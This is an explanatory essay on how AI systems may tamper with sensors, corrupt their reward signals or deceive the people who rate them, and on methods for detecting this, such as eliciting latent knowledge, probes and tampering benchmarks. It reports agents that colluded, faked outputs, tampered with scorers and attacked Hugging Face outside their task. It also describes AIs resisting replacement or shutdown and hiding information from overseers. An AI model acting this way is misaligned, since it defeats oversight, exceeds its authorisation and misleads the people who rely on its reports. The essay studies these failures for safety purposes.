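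The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to lose information about the world, because they replace the observations that would provide it. The reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and can still receive all its other input, so it could know exactly how dirty the tank was while giving itself the maximum reward.

An agent that has faked its reward may still be harmful. In a second version of the set-up, the environment can change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simple case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it gets full reward as long as its code stays intact. At the waterworks, such an AI would have a reason to stop the town from replacing it.

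### Scoring the water

The agents that use the box all calculate their scores from observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then score possible futures by what the model implies about the state of the environment. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were, not about what he could see. He could also watch a film without changing his beliefs about the real world.

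Hibbard tested the idea on a toy environment with three on/off variables that change in a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but it chooses not to because it predicts that it would then miss any slips and its guesses would get worse, eventually becoming no better than a coin toss. An agent whose goal depends on something it can't observe therefore has a reason to keep its other observations accurate.

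A waterworks AI built this way would predict that dipping the sensor in a jug leaves the tank's purity at 0.2, and it would give the plan a score of 0.2. A reading of 1.0 from the jug would be no evidence about the tank.

An AI can also tamper with its own utility function, for example by changing its goal from clean water to high readings. Hibbard proves that, under some common assumptions, an agent able to do this would choose not to, because it would judge the change by the function it already has. An AI that wants clean water would foresee that its modified self would leave the tank dirty, so it would reject the change.

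Hibbard's results on self-delusion come from two worked examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep observing also depends on the environment being unpredictable. If the environment always followed its pattern, an agent with an accurate model could work out the third variable without looking, so it would have no reason to value further observations. A bigger difficulty is that the designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find parts of its own model that match "John Smith" and "healthy". If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching.

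### When the score may be corrupt

Having the right goal isn't enough if the agent can't tell how well it is achieving it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game found it could score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the paper's mathematical model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward. The agent sees only the observed reward, but the designers want it to maximise the true one.

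"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem about regret, which is the true reward an agent loses by not knowing which world it is in. If the observed reward could be corrupted in any way at all, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that produces the same observations. Suppose that in one world treating the water gives a true purity of 0.9 and dipping the sensor gives 0.2, while in the mirror world treatment gives 0.1 and dipping gives 0.8. In both, the sensor reads 0.9 after treatment and 1.0 after dipping. Treatment is the better action in the first world and dipping is better in the second, and an AI that picks the worse action loses 0.7 in either. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.35 on average in each world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

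Anyone who knows some chemistry would find the mirror world absurd, so real agents aren't in such a hopeless position. But the agent has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the readings. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, since a reward signal that could be arbitrarily corrupt has no connection to the truth.

They also compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward as evidence about true reward. They assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have high true reward and that the agent can move freely between them. In the worst case, both agents lose 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, each loses 0.9 out of a possible 1. The second agent doesn't aim to tamper with anything, but it can't learn which states are corrupt, so it settles in the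 one that looks best on the evidence it has, and that state may be corrupt. This supports the dependence claim about outcomes, but not about intent.

The robot learns the value of standing in the shower only while standing in the shower, so it never gets evidence that the reward there is inflated. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered agents that can learn about one state while in another. Such an agent can work out a state's true reward if it can observe that state from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If at most one place is corrupt, three are enough, because at least two of the observations will be correct and agree.

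The waterworks AI could learn how good or bad it is to dip its sensor in the jug from the town's regulations, from an engineer who reviews the plan in an office across town, or from stories about officials who faked their records. None of these sources depends on that sensor. Everitt and colleagues thought that stories and occasional careful human evaluations were the safest of the methods they considered. But if every source is wrong in the same way, the agent can't detect the error. The number of sources therefore matters less than whether they fail independently, as with the second check at the valve.

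Another approach is to make the AI optimise less hard. Suppose 100 plans have predicted readings above 0.85. Of these, 98 treat the water and give an actual purity of 0.9, and two tamper with the readings and give 0.2. The tampering plans have the highest predicted readings, so an AI that maximises the reading will pick one of them. An AI that picks at random from the 100 gets an average purity of 0.886. Random choice protects the town only while honest plans greatly outnumber tampering plans, and an AI that is good at inventing ways to tamper could change that ratio.

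### Whether trained systems want reward

Much of this work assumes an agent that tries to maximise its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an AI with rewards doesn't generally produce such an agent, and that reward only makes some kinds of behaviour more likely. His example is eating pizza with friends. The brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, which were mostly about the friends and the nearby shop. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might come to care more about reward, but most people think about the pizza itself.

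In another of Turner's examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a reward button when it puts trash in a bin. The AI develops habits of noticing trash and picking it up, and later learns that the button exists. Turner argues that the AI has no particular reason to want the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about it. The AI even has a reason to avoid pressing it, since that would train the AI to care about buttons instead of trash.

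One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that this does not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution did not produce people who aim at reproductive fitness. If the AI gets reward exactly when trash goes in the bin, training selects as strongly for caring about trash as for caring about reward.

Turner later restricted the argument to a family of methods called model-free policy gradients, and he acknowledges in the essay that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. Critics replied that the argument therefore covers a narrow class of systems and doesn't describe the language models people use. This criticism is reasonable, because language models are trained on text about reward and scoring before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore already produce thoughts about getting a high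 score, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point.

He still expects that models will rarely seek the reward signal for its own sake, and there is some evidence for this. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Models much more often find unintended solutions, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to tests instead of code that works. A model can do that without caring about reward.

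An AI may dip the sensor because it wants reward, or because dipping worked during training and became a habit. The town's tank is dirty in both cases, so the distinction matters less to the town than to the theory. If the AI ever tried dipping in training, it scored 1.0 instead of 0.9, and the algorithm strengthened whatever led it to dip. Turner's argument is a good reason to reject the idea that trained agents must be reward maximisers by definition, but it isn't a reason to expect them to care about the water.

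### Goals in a model that changes

Designers who want the AI to care about the water have to specify which part of its world model represents the water, and the model may change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. The agent now has a better model of the world but can't tell which states of the world are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

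At the waterworks, for example, the AI's first model might give each tank a single purity number. A better model might replace that number with the concentrations of 200 substances, and the goal "keep purity above 0.9" would then not refer to anything in the new model.

An agent can avoid the crisis by having a goal about its inputs, which remain the same kind of thing whatever model of the world it adopts. De Blanc rejects this option because inputs are only a proxy for the changes people want, and an agent may manipulate them. Designers therefore face a tradeoff, because the goal that is easiest to keep well-defined also leads the AI to tamper with its sensors.

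De Blanc tried to translate goals between models by finding the mapping that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it thinks has four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. The mapping matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

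If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same mapping would have given full value to the fourth of the five squares and about half value to the middle one. It isn't clear that the designer would have wanted this. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

### The pointers problem

People's goals are about things in their own world models. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that people care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from their senses. They care about how these things really are, not just how they seem. But some of the things people care about may not exist. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy doesn't just want to believe that they are, and it is unclear what an AI should do for this person if there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is semantic grounding applied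 to what people want, and solving it means finding out what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's model.

Wentworth shows how some obvious methods fail. An AI might show people pictures of possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. People would give a low rank to worlds where news reports show mass graves, but they couldn't penalize a world for killings that don't appear in the pictures. The AI might conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. Here people's judgement plays the same role as the sensor in the jug.

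People could instead rank the AI's possible actions, but they can't foresee all the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern person's. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their choices don't reveal how much they value the happiness of strangers they will never affect.

An AI that adopts the human model of the world will inherit its mistakes, but if it uses its own model, some of the things people value may be undefined in it. Wentworth doesn't think this is always hopeless. The concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could recognise it, because examining one tree helps to predict others. "Safe drinking water" probably corresponds to such a pattern too, since water that makes one person ill will often make others ill, but it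 is less clear that "a flourishing town" does.

### Whether a better model leads to a better goal

A participant in an online discussion argued roughly that a good utility function is defined through the AI's world model, so it can improve as the model does. A critic agreed that a better model makes it possible in principle to specify a goal closer to what people value. But the critic saw no reason to think that people would understand the model well enough to find the right concept in it and direct the AI towards it.

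The first participant conceded that this wouldn't happen automatically. It would require a procedure for locating the target concept, and he considered finding such a procedure the core problem of alignment. He was hopeful because human brains had already had to solve a similar problem. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how hard the search would be.

The sensor example supports the critic. An AI with a crude model might have one variable for both the water and the reading. It could never plan to dip the sensor, because it couldn't foresee that the reading would stop matching the water. Only a better model, with a variable for each, can express either the right goal, which is about the water, or the wrong one, which is about the reading. Which goal the AI pursues depends on its training.

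Stating the goal in words doesn't remove the difficulty. In another discussion, a participant argued that an AI with a correct map of the world would still be under pressure to distort the words in its goal, because "ensure human flourishing" is easier to achieve if the meaning of "flourishing" can change. Someone replied that this happens only if the part of the system that pursues the goal also controls the part that interprets it. The first participant answered that if the parts are separate, the pursuing part can try to fool the interpreting part, which would be sensor tampering inside a single machine.

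### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked hard to get past a check without doing what the check was for. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent has to get the flag by exploiting a particular weakness in a piece of software. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

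OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them left messages in a shared store of software packages. Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They called agents that had already seen a flag "poisoned".

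Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, interfere with the scorer and alter their own transcripts. Some ended their runs to set off "tripwires" that would send the others information about how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked a command's output, though METR saw only small-scale instances.

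The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. METR found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer," not by stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the most common reason was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials.

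The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their assignment and went ahead anyway, which is harder to excuse than the runs in which Claude believed its targets were part of the exercise.

Even so, they don't fit neatly into the table's column for an AI that cares about the reading. An agent that ends its own run to help the others isn't maximising its own score. Some agents also worked together on the intended solutions, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. Written reasoning is uncertain evidence of motive, since a model that writes about getting a pass may want the pass itself or may just be describing the task loosely. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material, and it describes them as often unreliable. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so the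 incident is weak evidence about how common such behaviour is. However, The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of agents built by leading AI companies going against what their users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They were trying hard to defeat a check on transcripts that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. If the agents had known this, they could have submitted the flags they worked out in the first few hours, and the attack on Hugging Face might never have happened. But they would still have cheated, and OpenAI would have had passing scores for tasks that nobody could solve.

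## When the people training the system are the ones deceived

The AI that dips its sensor in a jug of bottled water can tell that the tank is dirty, but the people watching the display can't. If those people also supply the AI's training signal, they will give the dip a high score, and training will make the AI more likely to repeat it. An AI could therefore detect false readings perfectly and still learn to produce them.

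### Ratings from people who see part of the result

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed training in which human raters see only part of what an AI did. In their model, the raters use what they see to infer what probably happened, and they score the AI on that inference. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest expected score, which may not be the behaviour with the best results.

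Suppose the waterworks AI has to clean a filter, and the raters see only its log. A clean filter is worth 1 to the town and a dirty one 0. A careful method works 80% of the time and logs an error when it fails. A quick method works 50% of the time but suppresses error messages, so its log never shows an error. In the raters' experience, a log without errors has nearly always meant a clean filter, so they give such a log 0.9 and a log with an error 0. The AI can also use the careful method and write a long report. Reading the report takes staff time, for which the raters subtract 0.05, but it convinces them completely when the filter is clean.

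| Method | Value to the town | Average score from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Careful, with a long report | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Quick, with errors suppressed | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Training on these scores selects the quick method, which is the worst of the three for the town. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the AI raises its score by making the raters overestimate its results. If the AI had no way to suppress errors, training would select the long report, although the town would be better off without it. They call this overjustification, because the AI accepts a worse result in order to correct the raters' doubts. They prove that any policy that gets the best possible scores but is not the best for the people it serves must show at least one of these faults when compared with the best policy.

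The proof holds even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Programmers often suppress error messages just to keep a log tidy, and an AI could pick up that habit, and training could strengthen it.

Developers can sometimes correct the scores if they know what the raters saw and how they interpreted it. Someone who knows that the quick method hides its errors would take its clean log to mean a 50% chance that the filter is clean, and would lower its score from 0.9 to 0.5. Lang and colleagues found that in some cases this kind of correction recovers everything that matters about what the raters value. In other cases, several sets of values fit the ratings equally well, no matter how many ratings the developers collect.

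### Hiding information with good intentions

An AI may also hide things from people because it is trying to help them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) studies an assistant that wants what its human partner wants but has to find out what that is. Each sees only part of the situation. The paper proves that the best possible assistant sometimes has to interfere with what the human sees.

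One reason an AI might withhold information is to send a signal. Suppose it knows that one of several pumps has a hidden fault, but it can communicate with the plant's manager only by choosing which specification sheets to pass on. If the manager knows that the AI withholds the sheets of faulty pumps, she can tell from a missing sheet which pump to avoid. She loses some details about that pump but learns that it is faulty, which is the most important fact about it.

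The assistant may also hide information to learn what the human likes. Suppose the manager will buy one water filter today, and the assistant will then buy 20 more. Filters A and B make the water taste different, and the assistant doesn't know which taste she prefers. The right taste is worth 1 per filter. A is on sale today, which is worth 3, so if the manager sees the prices, she will buy A whatever her taste. If the assistant hides the prices, her choice will reveal her preference. She loses at most 2 today, but the assistant can then get the taste right on all 20 later purchases instead of about 10. The assistant would have no reason to hide the prices if the manager could tell it what she likes.

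People's mistakes can give an AI another reason to hide details from them. In a common model, people choose the better of two options more reliably when the difference between them looks larger. Suppose repair A is better than repair B by either 3 or 7 units, with equal chances. In one version of the model, a person who sees the true difference chooses wrongly about 4.7% of the time when it is 3 and 0.1% when it is 7, for an average loss of about 0.07 units. If the AI hides the details, the person expects a difference of 5, chooses wrongly about 0.7% of the time and loses about 0.03 units on average.

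So an overseer who discovers that an AI has hidden something can't conclude from this alone that the AI has bad values. The overseer might still sensibly forbid all hiding, because the benefits of hiding in these examples are modest and an AI with bad aims could give the same explanations.

### Asking the model what it knows

If the overseers can't see the tank, they could ask the AI about it. But it is hard to train the AI to answer truthfully when nobody can check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many defences using plans too complicated for people to follow, and people can watch the room only through a camera.

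The AI includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video gets a good judgement. The search might find a plan that stops a thief, or one that lets the thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, and the two predicted videos could look identical. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow account for the false picture. That information is the predictor's latent knowledge, and the problem is how to get the AI to report it.

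An obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues think this is plausible, since the predictor has already computed what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

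But the training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" looks up the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is and states it in human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't separate them. When a plan removes the diamond but fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

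Errors in the training data make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 wrong. A perfect direct translator matches only 9,900 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000, so training favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. The builder might have one person operate the vault and try to fool another, then use the operator's answers as labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the case wrong, so training would penalise it. The breaker replies that a reporter could instead imitate a more thorough observer who checks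 all 100 flaws. That reporter would pass the training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it. For example, a program might predict a protein's shape even though nobody can say why it folds that way. Finally, the builder proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. De Blanc's agent had the same problem when it discovered that its corridor had five squares.

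These examples show how the methods could fail, but we can't tell from them how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that will still work on systems much more capable than people. A developer checking a particular model could reasonably accept a lower standard.

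### Different causes, same reading

ARC, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, later pursued a way to detect tampering that doesn't rely on the AI's answers. Sensors at the waterworks usually agree because they all measure the same water. If an AI has tampered with them, they agree because the AI made the fake readings consistent. ARC hopes that these two reasons for a good reading correspond to distinct mechanisms inside the predictor, and that a feasible computation can always distinguish mechanisms that are different enough. Overseers could then reject any plan whose predicted success came from an unusual mechanism.

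The composite number 561, which passes the Fermat test as if it were prime, shows how this could fail. Fermat's rule is that if *p* is prime and doesn't divide *a*, then *a* raised to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. A prime passes the test because the rule applies to the number itself. For 561, the rule applies to each of its factors:

- *a*² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
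- *a*¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.
- *a*¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17.

If *a* has no factor in common with 561, *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three factors, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560 exactly. It therefore also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. The test gives the same result for 561 as for a prime, but only because of a coincidence among 561's factors.

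Such coincidences are rare, but a search can find them. Suppose someone defines a prime as a number that passes the Fermat test for every *a*, then asks a computer for the smallest prime above 3 that is divisible by 3. No prime fits, so the computer returns 561, which passes the test but isn't prime. Similarly, an AI searching for plans that lead to clean readings is most likely to end up tampering when the water is very hard to clean.

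A better test shows that 561 is composite by examining smaller powers. With *a* = 2, the powers 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67² also leaves 1 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 must be composite. ARC points out that nobody has an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to this one, and that mathematicians had only the weaker test for a long time. A trained predictor might similarly contain the weaker test without there being any practical way to find the stronger one from it.

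ARC estimates perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of its hope is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. If the hope is false, training a reporter to be honest won't help, because no reporter could learn to recognise the tampering. Studying the predictor's internal workings would fail for the same reason. Developers would then need some other protection, such as sensors so robust that faking their readings is harder than doing the job. ARC considers relying on such sensors dangerous if the most capable AI systems are all looking for ways to defeat them.

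In the online discussion of ARC's argument, one participant objected that the example concerns capability rather than alignment. The participant argued that an AI can't recognise a kind of tampering it has never encountered, and that developers can fix this by catching an instance and training on it. The participant added that an AI could hardly tamper by a method it didn't know about. A respondent answered that it could, because it only needs to predict that a plan will produce good readings, just as someone can find that 561 passes the Fermat test without knowing that it is composite. The respondent also granted that the AI couldn't exploit a kind of interference whose effects it couldn't predict.

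The same participant doubted that a realistic world model could be so opaque. A model that traces causes and effects should contain some state that differs depending on whether anyone has touched the sensor. The participant thought this might even be provable mathematically. The defender agreed that a model without such a state would be bizarre, and expected that researchers could find some way to rule it out. This objection seems strong for simple tampering, such as dipping a sensor in a jug, because it is hard to see how an AI could predict the reading without representing the jug. It is less convincing for a plan with thousands of steps, where the effect on the sensor might emerge from many small interactions.

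Another participant argued that a test is of no use to overseers unless they can find it. The number example shows only that finding such a test can be hard. Others proposed practical checks. A technician can test a sensor with a known input, as one tests a scale with a known weight. A designer could also put a tag inside the diamond that continually proves its identity with a secret code, so that an AI would have to break the code to fake the video.

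### Redwood's tampering tests

Researchers at Redwood Research ran the first experiments designed to exploit this kind of structure. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. The measurements were always correct in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they were sometimes all positive even though the outcome had not occurred. The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn the models into detectors of these fake successes without using the true answers for the untrusted examples.

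In the diamond collection, each example was a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" took turns acting on a vault. Three measurements checked whether the vault's contents had a diamond's shine, hardness and name. In one fake success, the robber replaced the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector had rigged the other two checks.

The most successful method overall used failed tampering attempts as training data. At the waterworks, an AI might fake two sensors and miss the third, which would then disagree with them. Overseers can collect such disagreements as known examples of tampering, and use the trusted examples as known cases without tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell these two groups apart, then used it on cases where all the measurements were positive, hoping that it would recognise successful tampering too.

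| Collection | Example of a fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone, but all three checks find one | Four methods clearly beat the simplest ones, and the best scored 0.93 |
| Generated stories | An AI forges a bank's website instead of earning a profit | The failed-tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A revised text has the expected features for another reason | The same probe beat the simplest methods by a moderate margin |
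| Function correctness | A program meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No method clearly beat the simplest ones |

The score of 0.93 is the probability that the probe rates a random real success as more genuine than a random fake one. The researchers set a cut-off meant to let through 5% of the fakes, and it let through 3.8%. The paper is inconsistent about how close the diamond results came to those of a probe trained on the true answers, so it is hard to judge how much room for improvement remained.

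In one variant of the stories, the researchers added a passage stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe stopped working, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether tampering had occurred, a failure much like the human simulator. Training the whole model for the task worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

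The models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had written or generated all the tampering themselves. No AI was trying to evade the detectors. The results on the programs and stories were encouraging, but Roger and colleagues expected their methods to fail in some of the most important cases.

### Reading answers that a model withholds

More recent work has mostly examined an easier problem, in which people know the right answer and the model withholds it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method measures a language model's internal activity at each answer to a multiple-choice question. It then picks the answer whose activity lies furthest along a direction that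 separated right from wrong answers on other questions.

Dingeto tested a method for identifying the correct answer on eight models from five families that had been instructed to answer wrongly. It succeeded 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions whose answers the models didn't know. Guessing among four answers would give 25%. The method reached 85% on a model trained to answer wrongly unless it saw a trigger, but only 63% on one trained to hide its ability more naturally by imitating a weaker model. When developers had used training to remove the knowledge from a model, the method did no better than on questions whose answers the model had never known.

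The direction also seems to affect what the model does. When Dingeto shifted one model's activity at a wrong answer along this direction, the model chose that answer about 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for shifts along random directions.

This can help show whether a model is hiding an ability, but it does not solve the problem of the vault. The main version of the method requires an answer key to find the direction. On quiz questions, the true answer is also the one an informed person would give, so the direction might represent either the truth or what such a person would say. Telling these apart would require questions on which the model has better information than people do. Dingeto also concedes that a model trained to evade the method can defeat it. If developers used such a readout to decide which behaviour to reward, they would risk training the model to evade it.

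Other researchers train one language model to answer questions about another's internal activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that such a model can develop blind spots for particular concepts when it is trained on activity from models that are hiding something.

 Overseers who rely on a reader of this kind therefore have to check the reader as well as the model.

Two further proposals aim to get the knowledge from the model itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) introduces a method that gives a model a second persona, which can access the model's internal states and reports on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under evaluators of varying quality while telling it how good each one is. After training, developers tell the model that an ideal evaluator is judging it. This could work if the model correctly extends the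 pattern from weak to strong evaluators. But no evaluator in training can see everything the model knows, so the training data can't determine what the model will take an ideal evaluator to be.

Models also leave out relevant information when nobody has trained them to conceal it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. In all 19 models, a measure of how unexpected the text was to the model rose after the change, but almost none reported that anyone had interfered. When a model did mention the oddity, it attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo or a joke. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for conversations with a falsified history. Some models could identify the falsification when asked, but all 14 mentioned it unprompted in fewer than 1% of their replies. An overseer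 who relies on models to report problems unprompted will therefore usually get no report.

### What the overseers need the model to know

All these methods require the model to represent the difference between a real success and a fake one. *MechELK* (2026) proposes a formal definition of latent knowledge, under which a model knows an answer if some weighted sum of its internal activity is higher for the true answer than for every false one. This is too easy to satisfy for a single question, because with thousands of numbers to weigh and only four answers, some weighted sum will almost always rank any chosen answer first, even a false one. The definition becomes informative if the same weights have to work on many questions, including questions that were not used to choose them.

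Even a perfect reporter can reveal only what the model knows. Suppose a model represents the tampering in 90% of cases, and its reporter reveals 80% of those. The overseers then learn of 72% of the tampering. If the model represents the tampering in only 20% of cases, a reporter that reveals everything still catches only 20%. On the night of the replay attack, the waterworks AI had no hidden knowledge of the pollutant, so an honest reporter would have reported to the town that the water was clean.

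This supports a limited version of the dependence claim. Overseers who want to use an AI's knowledge to check its behavior need its beliefs to be reliable, at least about the things they ask. That gives the overseers a reason to value reliability, but reliability doesn't give the AI better aims. The AI with the jug has accurate beliefs about the tank, so a probe could expose its trick, but those beliefs also help it choose a trick that the raters won't notice.

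Developers may therefore have to choose what to let a model know. Removing its knowledge of how people fake sensor readings will make it worse at planning to fake them, but also worse at recognising an attacker's fakes, and will leave less for a probe to detect. If the model then came across a tampering plan while searching for good readings, it and its overseers might not know what the plan did. A program searching for primes can similarly accept 561, which passes a common primality test but is not prime.

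## Whether reality corrects values as it corrects beliefs

When overseers reward a faked reading, nothing that happens in the tank will reveal their mistake. But an AI that wrongly expects the water to be clean will sooner or later get an observation that doesn't fit. The asymmetry claim, that reality corrects beliefs but not values, generalises from this difference. If the claim is right, an AI's beliefs should improve as it becomes more capable, but its developers will have to give it good values themselves.

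### Where the claim comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2022 that reality corrects wrong beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct wrong goals. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he wrote in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Questions about what the world is like, and about which actions have which effects, have roughly one set of right answers. A simple training process that rewards accurate prediction therefore pushes a system towards those answers and repairs the faulty reasoning behind its errors. But an agent could hold any of a great many goals without contradiction. Its goal can match what the developers want in every case they test and differ everywhere else, without causing any failed predictions.

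Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped both people's skills and their desires according to how many descendants they left. The skills kept working far outside the conditions that produced them, and eventually got people to the Moon, but the desires stopped tracking reproduction. He concludes that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning that they will still work in situations unlike training where its alignment fails.

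His colleague Soares developed the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies them all, as arithmetic underlies every sum. He compares accurate thinking to a well that systems slide into as they improve. This improvement doesn't determine what a system uses its thinking for, so the goal is, in his words, a "free parameter".

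Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in plain English, lets certain characters switch it off and gives correct answers to moral questions. The company also trains it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. Then the AI becomes much more capable. The training against wishful thinking still works, because wishful thinking is a handicap whatever the AI's goals are. But the training to accept being switched off fails, because being switched off would get in the way of almost any goal. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

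### A penalty of 0.23 and a penalty of zero

Suppose the river at the waterworks turns cloudy on 90% of mornings after heavy rain, and the AI gives this a probability of only 0.6. A common way to score a prediction is to take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The AI loses 0.51 on a cloudy morning and 0.92 on a clear one, for an average of 0.55. A model that said 0.9 would lose 0.33 on average. The false belief therefore costs about 0.23 nats (natural-logarithm units) per observation:

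0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

If training moves the AI's estimate to 0.8, the penalty shrinks to about 0.04, and it disappears only at 0.9. Nobody has to know the true frequency for this to work, or even want the AI to learn it. Even a careless or malicious operator who trained the AI to predict the river would end up with one that was right about it.

If the sensor is bolted inside the tank during training, an AI that wants clean water and one that wants a high reading always choose the same action, treating the water, and both score 0.9. More nights of training would not separate their scores. Which goal the AI ends up with therefore depends on something other than the score, such as which one the training algorithm finds first.

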